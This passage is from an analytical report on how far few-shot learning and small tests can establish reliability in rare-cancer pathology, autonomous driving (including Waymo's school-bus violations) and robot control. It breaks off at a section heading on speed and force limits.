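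The study also counts shots by patient rather than by image, which helps prevent leakage but makes "5-shot" hard to interpret. Five shots are five images per class in the eye collection, where each patient has one image, but could be more than a hundred per class in the colon collection. With five shots, accuracy was 83–84% on the colon task and 30–41% on the eye task. The eye task is harder because it has five classes instead of two, but the smaller number of images may also explain part of the difference.

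### Rare cancers

The most thorough recent results on rare disease come from tissue slides. *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on 56 subtypes of rare cancer, using one, five or ten slides of each subtype, and repeated every experiment with ten random draws of the slides.

A digital slide is too large for most models to process at once, so software cuts it into small tiles. The pathologist's label applies to the whole slide, but many of its tiles may show healthy tissue. A method called PathPT first uses a pre-trained vision-language model to classify each tile. It then trains only on the tiles classified as normal and those whose predicted class matches the slide's label. It also learns its text prompts from the examples instead of using fixed descriptions of each cancer.

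With ten slides for each of 30 types of brain tumour, the best version of PathPT reached a balanced accuracy of 67.9%. The same pre-trained model scored about 41% with no examples, and random guessing would score 3%. This is a large gain from 300 labelled slides, and many pathologists rarely see some of these tumours.

Results on childhood cancers were weaker. Across four cancers with three to five subtypes each, the best average was 44.2% with one training slide per subtype, 54.3% with five and 55.1% with ten. Going from five slides to ten added little, partly because some subtypes had only about five training slides, so the sets of ten included repeats. On ovarian cancer, a more common disease, PathPT reached 82.0% with ten slides for each of five subtypes.

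PathPT depends heavily on its vision-language model's pre-training. On the brain tumours, it beat older methods only when it used the pre-trained model that was best at locating tumours without any examples. With the three other models, it did worse than methods that ignore text, probably because it was learning from inaccurate predictions. This fits the pre-training view, but it also suggests that PathPT will help less with cancers that were rare in the pre-training data too.

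The tests also leave out some of the hardest cases. The study by He and colleagues included only brain tumour types with at least 30 slides, which excluded the rarest ones. One subtype of childhood liver cancer had only ten slides, which left about five for testing, so each mistake changes its measured accuracy by about 20 points.

All the test slides came from the same collections as the training slides, and the slides from children all came from one hospital in Shanghai. Good few-shot results on a rare cancer at a hospital that supplied none of the examples are hard to find. The closest evidence is the brain-scan competition described earlier, where the best model detected strokes in Danish patients fairly well after fine-tuning on 21 cases from other countries. But strokes are common, so pre-training collections are more likely to include them than a rare cancer.

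### Example images in a prompt

Putting example images in the prompt of a general model is the easiest method for a clinic to try. One of the strongest results so far is from the wound study by Martvel and colleagues. On the first wound collection, the best model's error rate with well-chosen examples had a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 18%. On the second, the error rate was nearly a third, so the interval from the first is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

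The table compares the wound result with the best ones on rare cancers. The error rates for the cancers count every subtype equally.

| Task | Labels for adaptation | Test cases | Source of test cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 types of brain tumour (He and colleagues) | 300 slides | at least 450 slides | same archive as the training slides | 32% |
| Four childhood cancers (He and colleagues) | up to 150 slides | about 1,000 slides | same hospital as the training slides | 45% |
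| Ten types of wound (Martvel and colleagues) | 10 per prompt, from a pool of 1,219 | 250 photographs | one wound collection | 13% |

Only the wound result comes near an error rate a clinic might accept, and it needed the most labels. With ten random examples, the error rate was 36%, which is closer to what a clinic with only ten labelled photographs could achieve.

The best models may already do better with prompting than the evidence suggests, since Martvel and colleagues used small models and the disappointing results in *SMMILE* date from June 2025.

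The form of the question can also make a test easier than real practice. *Trustworthy Medical Imaging with Large Language Models* (2025), which studies false statements by language models about medical images, includes a prompt that tells the model to classify a brain scan as one of three types of tumour or as no tumour. The few-shot version adds a small set of labelled images, such as five, barely more than one per class. If a patient has a fourth type of tumour, every permitted answer is wrong. Most few-shot benchmarks have the same limitation, because every test case belongs to one of the classes in the support set. A clinic that sees rare diseases can't assume that every patient will fit one of those classes, so it needs a model that can also answer "none of these".

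### Products in hospitals

No product cleared for clinical use appears to let a hospital adapt it from a handful of examples. Cleared medical imaging products are typically trained on far more data before they reach the hospital. For example, INTContour, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2022, outlines tumours and healthy organs so that clinicians can plan radiotherapy. Innolitics' *INT Contour (K212274)*, a copy of the public record, describes networks that the manufacturer trained on a library of expert outlines, and mentions no retraining by hospitals. Clinicians must review every outline and correct it in other software if necessary. For a similar product, AutoContour, Innolitics lists an average of 700 training scans and 140 separate test scans for each structure.

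Some commercial outlining programs allow local retraining. According to *Incremental retraining, clinical implementation, and acceptance rate of deep learning auto-segmentation* (2023), hospitals need it because their practices differ, which makes a standard model less accurate. Klarity Medical advertises local training on its *AI Training Platform*, typically with 20 to 30 cases. The platform connects to AccuContour, an outlining program the FDA cleared in 2020, but Klarity presents the platform itself as a tool for research studies.

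*First Report On Physician Assessment and Clinical Acceptability of Custom-Retrained Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes retraining a commercial program on scans of patients whose prostate had been removed. After retraining on 30 or 60 local cases, the program's median overlap score for healthy organs was between 0.91 and 0.97, significantly better than the original program's for every organ but one. Six radiation oncologists then judged outlines without knowing whether a person or the software had drawn them.

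| What the outline shows | Software's outlines acceptable | Human outlines acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy organs to protect | 87% | 94% |
| Area to treat | 54% | 73% |

Sixty cases were therefore nearly enough for the organs but not for the area to treat, where even the human outlines often failed. Once the prostate has been removed, that area has no clear edge, so doctors have to judge where cancer cells might remain. Each case is a whole scan with outlines on many slices, so 60 cases contain far more data than 60 labelled photographs.

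FDA guidance allows manufacturers to plan changes that differ between hospitals or patients, according to Healthcare Dive. But Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised in the US from 2023 to 2025 had an authorised plan for changes of any kind.

Adapting a model to a single patient may be the most promising clinical use of very few examples. In some forms of radiotherapy, patients return for many sessions and have a new scan at each one. In a doctoral thesis, Raedler took a model trained on many patients and fine-tuned it on an expert's outlines of one patient's first scan, sometimes adding scans from earlier sessions. The adapted models outlined abdominal organs well enough for clinical use, with little or no correction. Training a model from scratch on a single patient's scans wasn't enough, as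 the pre-training view would predict.

Using the same patient for training and testing is legitimate here because the model will only ever be used on that patient. The expert's outlines take no extra work, since the treatment plan already requires them. A hospital with five cases of a rare disease has neither advantage. It needs a model that works on new patients, and Raedler's results don't show that five examples are enough for that.

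## The record in driving

Driving companies record millions of miles but still have few examples of rare objects, because nearly all the footage shows common ones such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, contains 15 hours of driving. *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts 27,701 cars in it but only 26 objects in the "police" class.

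### Ninety rare classes

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measure of this scarcity. It pools 423,798 images from eleven driving collections, and people checked every image for 90 rare classes, including wheelchairs, deer, forklifts, people on crutches and open car bonnets. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50.

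Many of these objects are rare only in driving data. Photos of cats and dogs are common on the web, so a pre-trained model has learned from many of them, but the animals are usually large and in the middle of the picture. In the driving images, half of the objects in the category that includes balls, shopping carts and wheelbarrows take up less than 28 × 28 pixels. Pre-training may therefore teach a model what a dog looks like without preparing it to detect one far down the road.

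Embacher and colleagues tested how well current models could find the rare images in the collection. They searched with either a written description of the class or five example images, whose embeddings the software averaged, much as a prototypical network does. The best model's average precision was 14.27% with text and 8.31% with images, where 100% would mean that every relevant image ranked above every irrelevant one. If 100 images showed a class, the model's top 100 results would include about 18 of them with text and 11 with the five examples. Some mistakes were easy to understand, such as returning ambulances in a search for medical staff or dirty windscreens in a search for fog.

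The advantage of text fits the earlier estimate that a class name is as useful as four to eight labelled images. But the low scores make it hard to test a few-shot learner on rare scenes. A developer who gathers test images by searching will mostly find the ones that models already recognise, so the measured accuracy will be too high. Embacher and colleagues avoided this by having people look at every image, which took eight months. Even at one minute per image, less than the annotators spent, the work would take about 7,000 hours.

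### Detecting objects from a few examples

A car has to find objects as well as name them, so researchers test few-shot learners on detection. The usual score is again average precision (AP), calculated here from the objects a detector finds and its false alarms. *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark built from nuImages, a collection of driving photographs with 18 labelled classes. The researchers gave each class the same number of examples and averaged the results over three random draws. The table shows their results for a detector pre-trained broadly on images and text, with the classes grouped by how often they appear in nuImages.

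| Examples per class | All classes | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.1 | 22.7 | 19.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 25.5 | 20.0 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 17.2 | 26.0 | 21.6 | 4.8 |

Pre-training accounts for most of the score. With narrower pre-training, the same kind of detector stayed below 3 AP no matter how many examples it had. Another model, GLIP, reached 17.0 AP with no examples.

The rare classes, such as pushchairs and debris, scored badly even though they had as many examples as cars did, and going from five examples to thirty hardly helped. This is partly because these classes are harder to define, since almost anything lying in the road counts as debris. Rarity also lowers the score directly. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the objects in each class and raises one false alarm per class in every 100 images. In 10,000 images containing 10,000 cars, it makes 8,000 correct car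 detections and 100 false ones. If the same images contain 20 pushchairs, it makes 16 correct pushchair detections and 100 false ones, so 86% of its pushchair detections are wrong. A car that braked for every pushchair detection would usually brake unnecessarily, and a stricter threshold would make it miss more pushchairs.

These figures are old, and in a 2024 competition on the benchmark, the winning team beat the baseline of Madan and colleagues by 23.3 points on average across the classes. But *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) describes a reason to read nuImages scores carefully. Accuracy depends greatly on which examples the detector gets, and Madan and colleagues also tried picking the best of several random sets for each class by testing them on held-out labelled images, which someone with only five examples of debris doesn't have.

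Few-shot examples are most useful where a driving company defines a class unusually. In nuImages, a "bicycle" includes its rider, and the cab of a lorry is labelled separately from its trailer. A model that learned these words from the web will draw the wrong box, and a few examples can correct this. The pre-training view predicts this result, since the model already recognises bicycles and only has to learn what the developers mean by the word.

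Ma, Hua and Kong (2025), in *AutoExpert*, attempted the harder task of placing a three-dimensional box around each object in nuScenes laser scans, using only written definitions and four to eight photographs per class. Their system fine-tunes an image detector on the photographs, uses a vision-language model to estimate each object's size and direction, and then searches for the position where a box of that size best fits the laser points. It scored 25.4 across 18 classes, about twice the pipeline's 12.1 before their improvements.

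Ma and colleagues designed the system to label recorded data, so it can use laser scans taken after the moment it is labelling, which a moving car can't do. It also needs more labelled data than the 72 to 144 training photographs, because they chose the wording for each class by testing it on 570 labelled frames.

Evidence on how many labels an ordinary detector would need comes from Tsujimoto (2025), who trained one on a tenth, a fifth and all of the nuScenes training data in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*.

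| Class | 10% of the data | 20% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 79.3 | 81.1 | 84.9 |
| Pedestrians | 68.9 | 73.2 | 83.6 |
| Motorcycles | 24.8 | 31.1 | 55.3 |
| Bicycles | 4.3 | 7.5 | 37.4 |
| Construction vehicles | 5.9 | 8.8 | 15.7 |

nuScenes has nearly 12,000 labelled boxes around bicycles, many of which show the same bicycle moments apart. A tenth of them is still over a thousand, far more than any few-shot learner gets, and the detector scored 4.3. It had no broad pre-training on images and text, so this isn't a test of the pre-training view. It does show how misleading an overall score can be, since a detector that is good at finding cars may miss most cyclists. Choosing the data helped somewhat. When Tsujimoto replaced half of the 20% sample with scenes picked for their bicycles and motorcycles, the bicycle score rose from 7.5 to 11.2.

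None of these detectors is good enough on rare classes for a car to depend on it alone. However, a driving system can brake for a solid object in its lane without knowing what the object is. Identifying the object matters more when the right action depends on what it is, as with an ambulance or a school bus.

### Driving in a new country

Traffic rules and the look of the roads both differ between countries. Wayve's system has driven under supervision in dozens of cities without local retraining, though the company used 500 hours of local data for American roads. This is the strongest evidence from a company on driving in new places, and it is good evidence that ordinary driving skill carries over, as the pre-training view predicts.

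It is much weaker evidence about rare scenes, because many of them may never have come up. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 500 hours is 10,000 miles. A scene that occurs once in 10,000 miles has a 37% chance of not appearing, and if it does, the developer will probably have only one or two examples. The scene may also call for behaviour that the model has never needed. For instance, American drivers usually have a legal duty to stop for a school bus, which British drivers don't have.

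### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had persistent trouble with school buses even in its home country. The case bears on whether a small staged sample can show that a system handles a rare scene. It isn't evidence about how well few-shot learners drive, because nobody has described Waymo's driving system as one.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars failed to do this. Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were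 blocking it, and drove on past the flashing lights.

Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after validation it called successful. The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, counted five more violations after 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school runs, and Waymo refused.

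In December Waymo filed a recall for the same 3,067 cars, naming the November update as the remedy rather than a new fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

In early December the district also offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers, and the session lasted four hours. School Transportation News reports no results from it. Waymo said it collected data on light patterns and conditions and was reviewing what it had learned, but how it used the data remains unknown. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, said Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards. By mid-January the district had counted 24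 violations in total.

The best-documented violation happened on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 in the morning, in clear weather, a bus stopped to pick up students with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver went past before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, another car followed it, and nobody crashed.

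The safeguard failed only when the assistant gave the wrong answer. The car had stopped, the software had flagged its uncertainty, and the assistant had time to look. Deferring to a person was also easier here than in most driving, because the car could wait safely. A better design might have required a second person to confirm any answer that would send the car past a possible school bus, since a mistaken "Yes" would only have caused a short delay.

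The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause, so it would be wrong to put the whole case down to that assistant, as the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) does. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, also disputes Waymo's explanation in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He points out that in many of the videos the cars never visibly stopped or slowed, so a fault that makes stopped cars start again can't explain those incidents. The question on 12 January also suggests that the software sometimes had trouble recognising the signals.

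Further violations occurred two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

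The inquiry does not establish that the software fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March. That would be an improvement, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a city without cameras on its buses would issue few citations regardless of how the cars drove.

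### How little seven buses can show

Suppose every bus in the parking lot gave one clean test, meaning that a Waymo car stopped for it and stayed stopped. If the seven tests were independent and typical of real roads, the zero-failure limit from the fifth section would be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/7} \approx 0.35.$$

The cars could still fail in up to 35% of encounters with school buses. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure.

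Four hours is long enough for many more than seven passes, and with 120 clean ones the formula would give a limit of 2.5%. But those passes would be far from independent, because they would involve the same seven buses in the same parking lot on the same day. They would also involve no traffic, so they could easily miss a fault that depends on it. By Waymo's account, the original fault depended on what the software predicted other road users would do, and on 12 January four human drivers passed the bus before the Waymo car did.

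A clean session would have been likely even if the software still had a serious fault. Koopman puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 200 cars. If each car met one stopped school bus per school day for 75 days, the fleet had 15,000 encounters, and 24 violations would be a failure rate of one in 625. At that rate, a system would have a 99% chance of passing seven tests and an 83% chance of passing 120. The session could have exposed a gross failure or supplied useful recordings of lights, but it could hardly have shown whether the fault was fixed.

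Even one failure in 1,000 might be too many, because on the same assumptions it would mean a violation in Austin every five school days. A system that only just met that target would have a 95% chance of failing the test by making at least one mistake in 3,000 encounters. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 28,000.

The missing count of encounters with buses also weakens comparisons with human drivers. Koopman compares 24 violations among 200 Waymo cars, or 12%, with a rate of roughly 1% for human drivers in the area. But a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car, so it probably meets more buses. Waymo's claim to do better than human drivers also has to be judged per encounter, and either side could be right depending on how many buses the cars met.

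### Fleet data and simulation

A driving company could reply to these calculations that its cars meet enough school buses on public roads that it doesn't need to stage encounters in a parking lot. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Even if a car met a stopped school bus only once in 1,000 miles, the fleet would have 2,000 encounters a week. It would reach 3,000 in about ten days, faster than most hospitals could collect that many test cases for a rare disease.

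But the encounters have to involve the current software. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025, and the fault appeared with a release in August. Koopman argues that most of those miles were on other versions, so they are a doubtful guide to the current one. Many updates don't affect how a car treats buses, so counting only miles since the last release would be too strict. But the August update did affect this without changing any rule about school buses, and Waymo evidently didn't foresee the effect. A developer who wants to use old evidence for a new version has to show by testing that the relevant behaviour hasn't changed.

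Somebody must also notice the failures. If software misses a stop signal, it may record an ordinary drive past a parked bus. Waymo found the first known case, on 22 September, through its own monitoring, but much of the public record exists because Austin had put cameras on its buses. Loose horses and people on crutches don't carry cameras, so a company would need reviewers to check a random sample of recordings, including those in which the software reported nothing unusual.

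Testing on public roads also exposes children to the errors it is meant to count. A company can reduce the danger by putting a safety driver in the car or by running the new software in the background while an older version or a person drives. Running it in the background shows whether the software would have stopped, but shows less about what would have happened next, because other drivers are reacting to what the car actually did.

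Simulation avoids the danger and can produce 3,000 encounters in an afternoon, with any mixture of weather, traffic and buses. A failure in a realistic simulation is valuable, because engineers can fix the fault before anyone meets it on a road. A clean run is harder to interpret. Let $u$ be the share of real encounters that differ in some important way from everything in the simulator. The failure rate on the road is then

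$$r = (1-u)\,r_{\text{sim}} + u\,r_{\text{new}},$$

where $r_{\text{sim}}$ is the failure rate on scenes like the simulated ones and $r_{\text{new}}$ is the rate on the rest. Suppose simulation has shown that $r_{\text{sim}}$ is 0.1%, but 2% of real encounters involve something that the simulator lacks, such as an unfamiliar pattern of lights, and the system fails in 10% of those. The real failure rate is about 0.3%, three times the simulated one. A million more simulated encounters wouldn't reveal the difference.

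Estimating $u$ requires real recordings, which are subject to the same limit. A developer would need about 3,000 randomly chosen encounters, all resembling something in the simulator, to show that fewer than one in 1,000 fall outside it. This is still easier than a road test, because human-driven cars can make the recordings without putting anyone at extra risk. Collecting that many encounters is quite feasible for school buses, but it would take three centuries for a scene that a whole fleet meets ten times a year.

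Few-shot learning makes the problem worse. A developer with five recordings of an overturned lorry can generate thousands of variations with rain, darkness or heavier traffic. But if all five lorries lie on their left side with the roof towards the camera, the variations may never show the wheels. If the developer also used those recordings to adapt the model, the simulated tests will resemble the training examples more closely than the next real accident does. A simulation of the software alone also leaves out the remote assistant, so it couldn't have predicted the wrong answer on 12 January.

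The testing view is therefore easier to defend in driving than in rare diseases, as long as the scene is common enough for a fleet to encounter it thousands of times. School buses are common enough, but most of the 30 rarest classes in *SearchAD* probably aren't. For those classes, simulation can add to real-world evidence but can't replace it.

### Avoiding the scene

A company that can't show that its cars handle a scene can try to keep them out of it, as Waymo has done. When its software turned out to let cars drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy, according to a 2026 NHTSA recall notice. It restricted freeway driving after a similar problem with closed construction zones on freeways, according to another NHTSA notice.

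Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated school buses in the same way. It could have avoided scheduled stops when children use them, or treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights showed. The second rule would require the software only to recognise a school bus, which is large, yellow and common in American pre-training images. The car would sometimes wait behind a parked bus for no reason, but the rule would also have removed the need for the question that the remote assistant got wrong.

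Restrictions of this kind are the most convincing use of the safeguards view in driving because they need few labels or none. They work best when a company can predict where or when a scene will occur. It can predict school buses from their timetables and floods from heavy rain, but it can't predict where a horse will get loose, so the car still has to recognise the horse in time to stop.

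## The record in robot control

Robot control should be easier to test than medicine or driving, since developers can run dozens of trials in a day. But recent tests on physical robots have been small, and they mostly count dropped or misplaced objects rather than anything that could injure a person.

### How small errors grow

A demonstration pairs the camera images and joint positions at each moment with the command given by the person guiding the robot. Ten demonstrations of ten seconds each, recorded 20 times a second, contain 2,000 such pairs. But neighbouring pairs are almost identical, and the object may start in nearly the same place every time, so a policy learns much less from these pairs than a classifier would from 2,000 varied photographs.

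Unlike an X-ray classifier's errors, a robot's errors make later ones more likely, because every movement changes what its cameras record next. If the gripper drifts a centimetre off its path, the next image shows a position that none of the demonstrations included. The next command is then more likely to be wrong, and may take the gripper further off course.

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and the policy makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each one. In the worst case, the first error takes the robot so far from the demonstrations that every later step is wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps is then about

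$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2},$$

whereas a classifier with the same error rate would get $\varepsilon T$ of $T$ images wrong. With an error rate of 0.1% and 200 steps, the robot averages about 20 wrong steps and the classifier 0.2 wrong images. Doubling the length of the task doubles the classifier's errors but roughly quadruples the robot's.

Real policies correct many small errors, but Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failing Forward* that developers train them mainly on successful runs, which contain few examples of recovery. In simulation, they trained a leading pre-trained policy, π0.5, on successful runs only. It succeeded in 60–71% of trials on three short tasks and in 39% on two longer ones, which each involved placing two objects. The 39% is about what two stages would give if each succeeded 62% of the time.

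### Learning from failed runs

Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to train on failures as well. They let the policy attempt the task, keep the runs that go wrong, and train two action generators, one on successes and one on failures. Generators of this type start from random numbers and refine them in several steps into a short sequence of movements. At each step, the method combines the success generator's prediction $s$ with the failure generator's prediction $f$:

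$$s - \lambda f, \qquad \lambda = \alpha\,(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two predictions and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Early in a task, successful and failed runs both reach towards the object, so the predictions point the same way and $\lambda$ is close to zero. When they diverge, for example because the gripper is about to close beside the object, $\lambda$ grows and steers the robot away from the failed movement.

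For the test on a physical arm, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 50 successful or corrected runs and 50 failed ones. The arm had to pick up a yellow cube from five starting positions, with ten trials at each. Without the failure guidance, the arm succeeded in 2, 0, 7, 9 and 7 trials at the five positions, an overall rate of 50%. With the guidance, the same trained model succeeded in 10, 8, 9, 10 and 9 trials, an overall rate of 92%.

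If the 50 trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 92% success rate with guidance is about 81% to 98%. The trials aren't fully independent, because ten trials from one position show little about other positions. This matters most for the 50% success rate without guidance. Its interval is 36% to 64% if the trials are independent, but about 3% to 97% if the five positions are treated as a sample of five. The same calculation with guidance gives about 82% to 100%, because success varied much less between positions. The guidance therefore made the policy more consistent as well as more successful, at least for one cube on one table.

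Performance was much worse in unfamiliar scenes. In simulation, π0.5 trained on successful runs stacked a red cube on a green one in 71% of trials, but in only 16% when the table was cluttered. With the full method, the figures were 85% and 48%. A policy that usually succeeds on a tidy table may therefore fail most of the time on a cluttered one. The method also needs failures to learn from. Collecting 50 failed attempts is harmless when a robot is stacking cubes, but could injure people when it is helping patients out of bed.

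### Twenty demonstrations or one video

FOCA, a June 2026 method from Nguyen and colleagues, trains a policy to anticipate later parts of the task, focusing on the area where the gripper will meet the object. It can also learn from computer-generated videos, which have no recorded commands.

FOCA reached 95.7% with 20 demonstrations on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated table-top tasks. LIBERO normally supplies 50 demonstrations per task, and π0.5 scores 96.9% in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues. On physical robots, FOCA raised success rates by up to 26 percentage points. This suggests that poor results with few demonstrations are partly due to the training method, and that better methods will reduce the number needed.

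In *See Once, Then Act*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a robot policy a single video of a person doing the new task and don't change the policy's weights. On five physical tasks not in its training data, such as stacking a block and beating a drum, the policy succeeded in 74% of trials, with ten trials per task. Two earlier policies that don't learn from a video succeeded in 4% and 10%.

This result is some of the best evidence for the pre-training view in robotics, since one video can show a robot that someone wants it to pour but can hardly teach it how. However, the policy first trained on 892,911 pairs of demonstrations and robot runs, and it succeeded in 96% of trials on tasks from that training, 22 points more than on new tasks. The gap suggests that new tasks also require skills the policy has only partly learned.

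Chen and colleagues then changed the number of objects and their layout, so that the scene no longer matched the video. Average success over five tasks fell from 0.80 to 0.70. They describe the policy as robust to such changes, but the test is too small to show that. With 50 trials in each condition, the results are consistent with anything from a 7-point improvement to a 27-point drop. Reliably detecting a true 10-point drop would take about 300 trials per condition. Changes in the camera angle and the surroundings had a larger effect than changes in lighting, which mattered little.

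### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz

In November 2026, Google DeepMind achieved a 96% success rate with robots in working car factories, where conditions are harder to control than in a laboratory. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes how humanoid robots made by Apptronik sorted loose metal brackets into containers at plants in Hungary and Germany. One AI model tracked the overall job, and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz treat the work as a proof of concept.

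The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), adds that the robots had to pick the brackets in the order the production line needed them. It also reports that DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. Neither account says how many demonstrations the model needed, so the result is not evidence about few-shot learners.

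The 96% is also hard to interpret without the number of trials. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, the true rate could be as low as 80%, but if they succeeded in 960 of 1,000, it is probably between 95% and 97%. The definition of a trial matters too. If each bracket counted as one trial, all ten brackets in a container would be correct only 66% of the time.

The table compares the tests on physical robots. Its intervals assume independent trials, so they are probably too narrow.

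| Test | Data for the new task | Trials | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowling, ball in a basket, pre-trained policy | 12 demonstrations | 40 | 40% | 25–57% |
| Zheng and colleagues, cube, no failure guidance | 50 successful or corrected runs, 50 failed | 50 | 50% | 36–64% |
| Zheng and colleagues, cube, with failure guidance | the same 100 runs | 50 | 92% | 81–98% |
| Chen and colleagues, five new tasks | one video per task | 50 | 74% | 60–85% |
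| Google DeepMind, car parts | not given | not disclosed | 96% | unknown |

Success on one task also does not reliably predict success on another. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of trials but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists results from a five-task test of an earlier model's hands. The model succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in, and between 32% and 44% of the time on the other three tasks.

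The formula in the fifth section converts a model's results on other tasks into an equivalent number of test cases. These five rates have a standard deviation of about 25 points, so a developer would learn about as much about one task's rate from the other four rates as from four trials of the task itself. Developers could probably predict better by comparing only similar tasks, but tasks that look similar, such as screwing in a bulb and unscrewing it, can still have different rates.

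### Failures near people

When a robot works near people, the harm its failures do matters more than how often it fails. A success rate doesn't measure that harm, just as an overall error rate doesn't in medicine. Suppose a robot serves 200 hot drinks a day. A policy that succeeds 96% of the time fails eight times a day, and if one failure in ten spills a drink on a customer, it burns about four people every five days. A policy that succeeds only 80% of the time but always fails by stopping short burns no one, though it leaves 40 customers a day waiting.

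Developers should therefore count dangerous failures separately, but these are rarer and so harder to measure. If a robot served 50 drinks in a test without spilling any on a person, the true rate of such spills could still be as high as 5.8%, which would mean almost 12 burns a day if it served 200 drinks a day.

Even very rare injuries add up in a large fleet. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to put the robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed. If each of 1,000 robots made 500 picks a day and failed at 4% of them, the fleet would fail 20,000 times a day. If only one failure in 100,000 injured someone, an injury would occur every five days on average.

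### Finding failures before and during use

Random trials usually miss rare failures. If a policy fails dangerously in one scene out of a thousand, 50 random trials have only a 5% chance of including such a scene. An automatic search can do better by moving objects, changing the lighting or altering the instruction in simulation, and then focusing on the changes that make the policy perform worse.

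Earlier researchers often listed failures by hand, such as slips and incomplete grasps. Zheng and colleagues instead let the policy fail by itself, which can produce failures that nobody thought to list. They also describe *From Mystery to Mastery*, a 2025 method that explores by trial and error. It uses a vision-language model to identify the failures, but it concentrates on visual errors.

This kind of search suits few-shot policies because it needs no further demonstrations and can run again after every adaptation. But it doesn't measure how often failures occur, because it looks for unusual scenes. As with simulated driving, finding no failures doesn't prove that a policy is safe, because the simulator may leave out something important, such as children.

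Other methods try to detect failures while the robot is working. SAFE, one of the methods Zheng and colleagues review, predicts failures on many tasks from the policy's internal representations. Others learn warning signs from emergency stops. According to Zheng and colleagues, such methods typically halt the robot without helping it recover, and have often been limited to a narrow range of tasks. A detector for a new task also has few examples of failure on that task to learn from, so it has to rely on failures looking similar across tasks.

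Suppose a policy fails in 8% of runs, and a detector catches 90% of those failures but also stops 5% of the successful runs. Then 0.8% of runs end in an undetected failure, and about four in ten alarms are false. That would be a good result on a workbench, where a false alarm delays work by a few seconds.

A robot working near people also has to detect a failure before it hurts someone. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that uses live video to catch failures such as spills during a task. Detecting a spill can stop the robot from carrying on with an empty cup, but it can't prevent a burn that the coffee has already caused. Preventing injuries is harder at higher speeds, because an arm moving at one metre per second travels half a metre during a half-second delay.

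### Limits on speed, force and workspace

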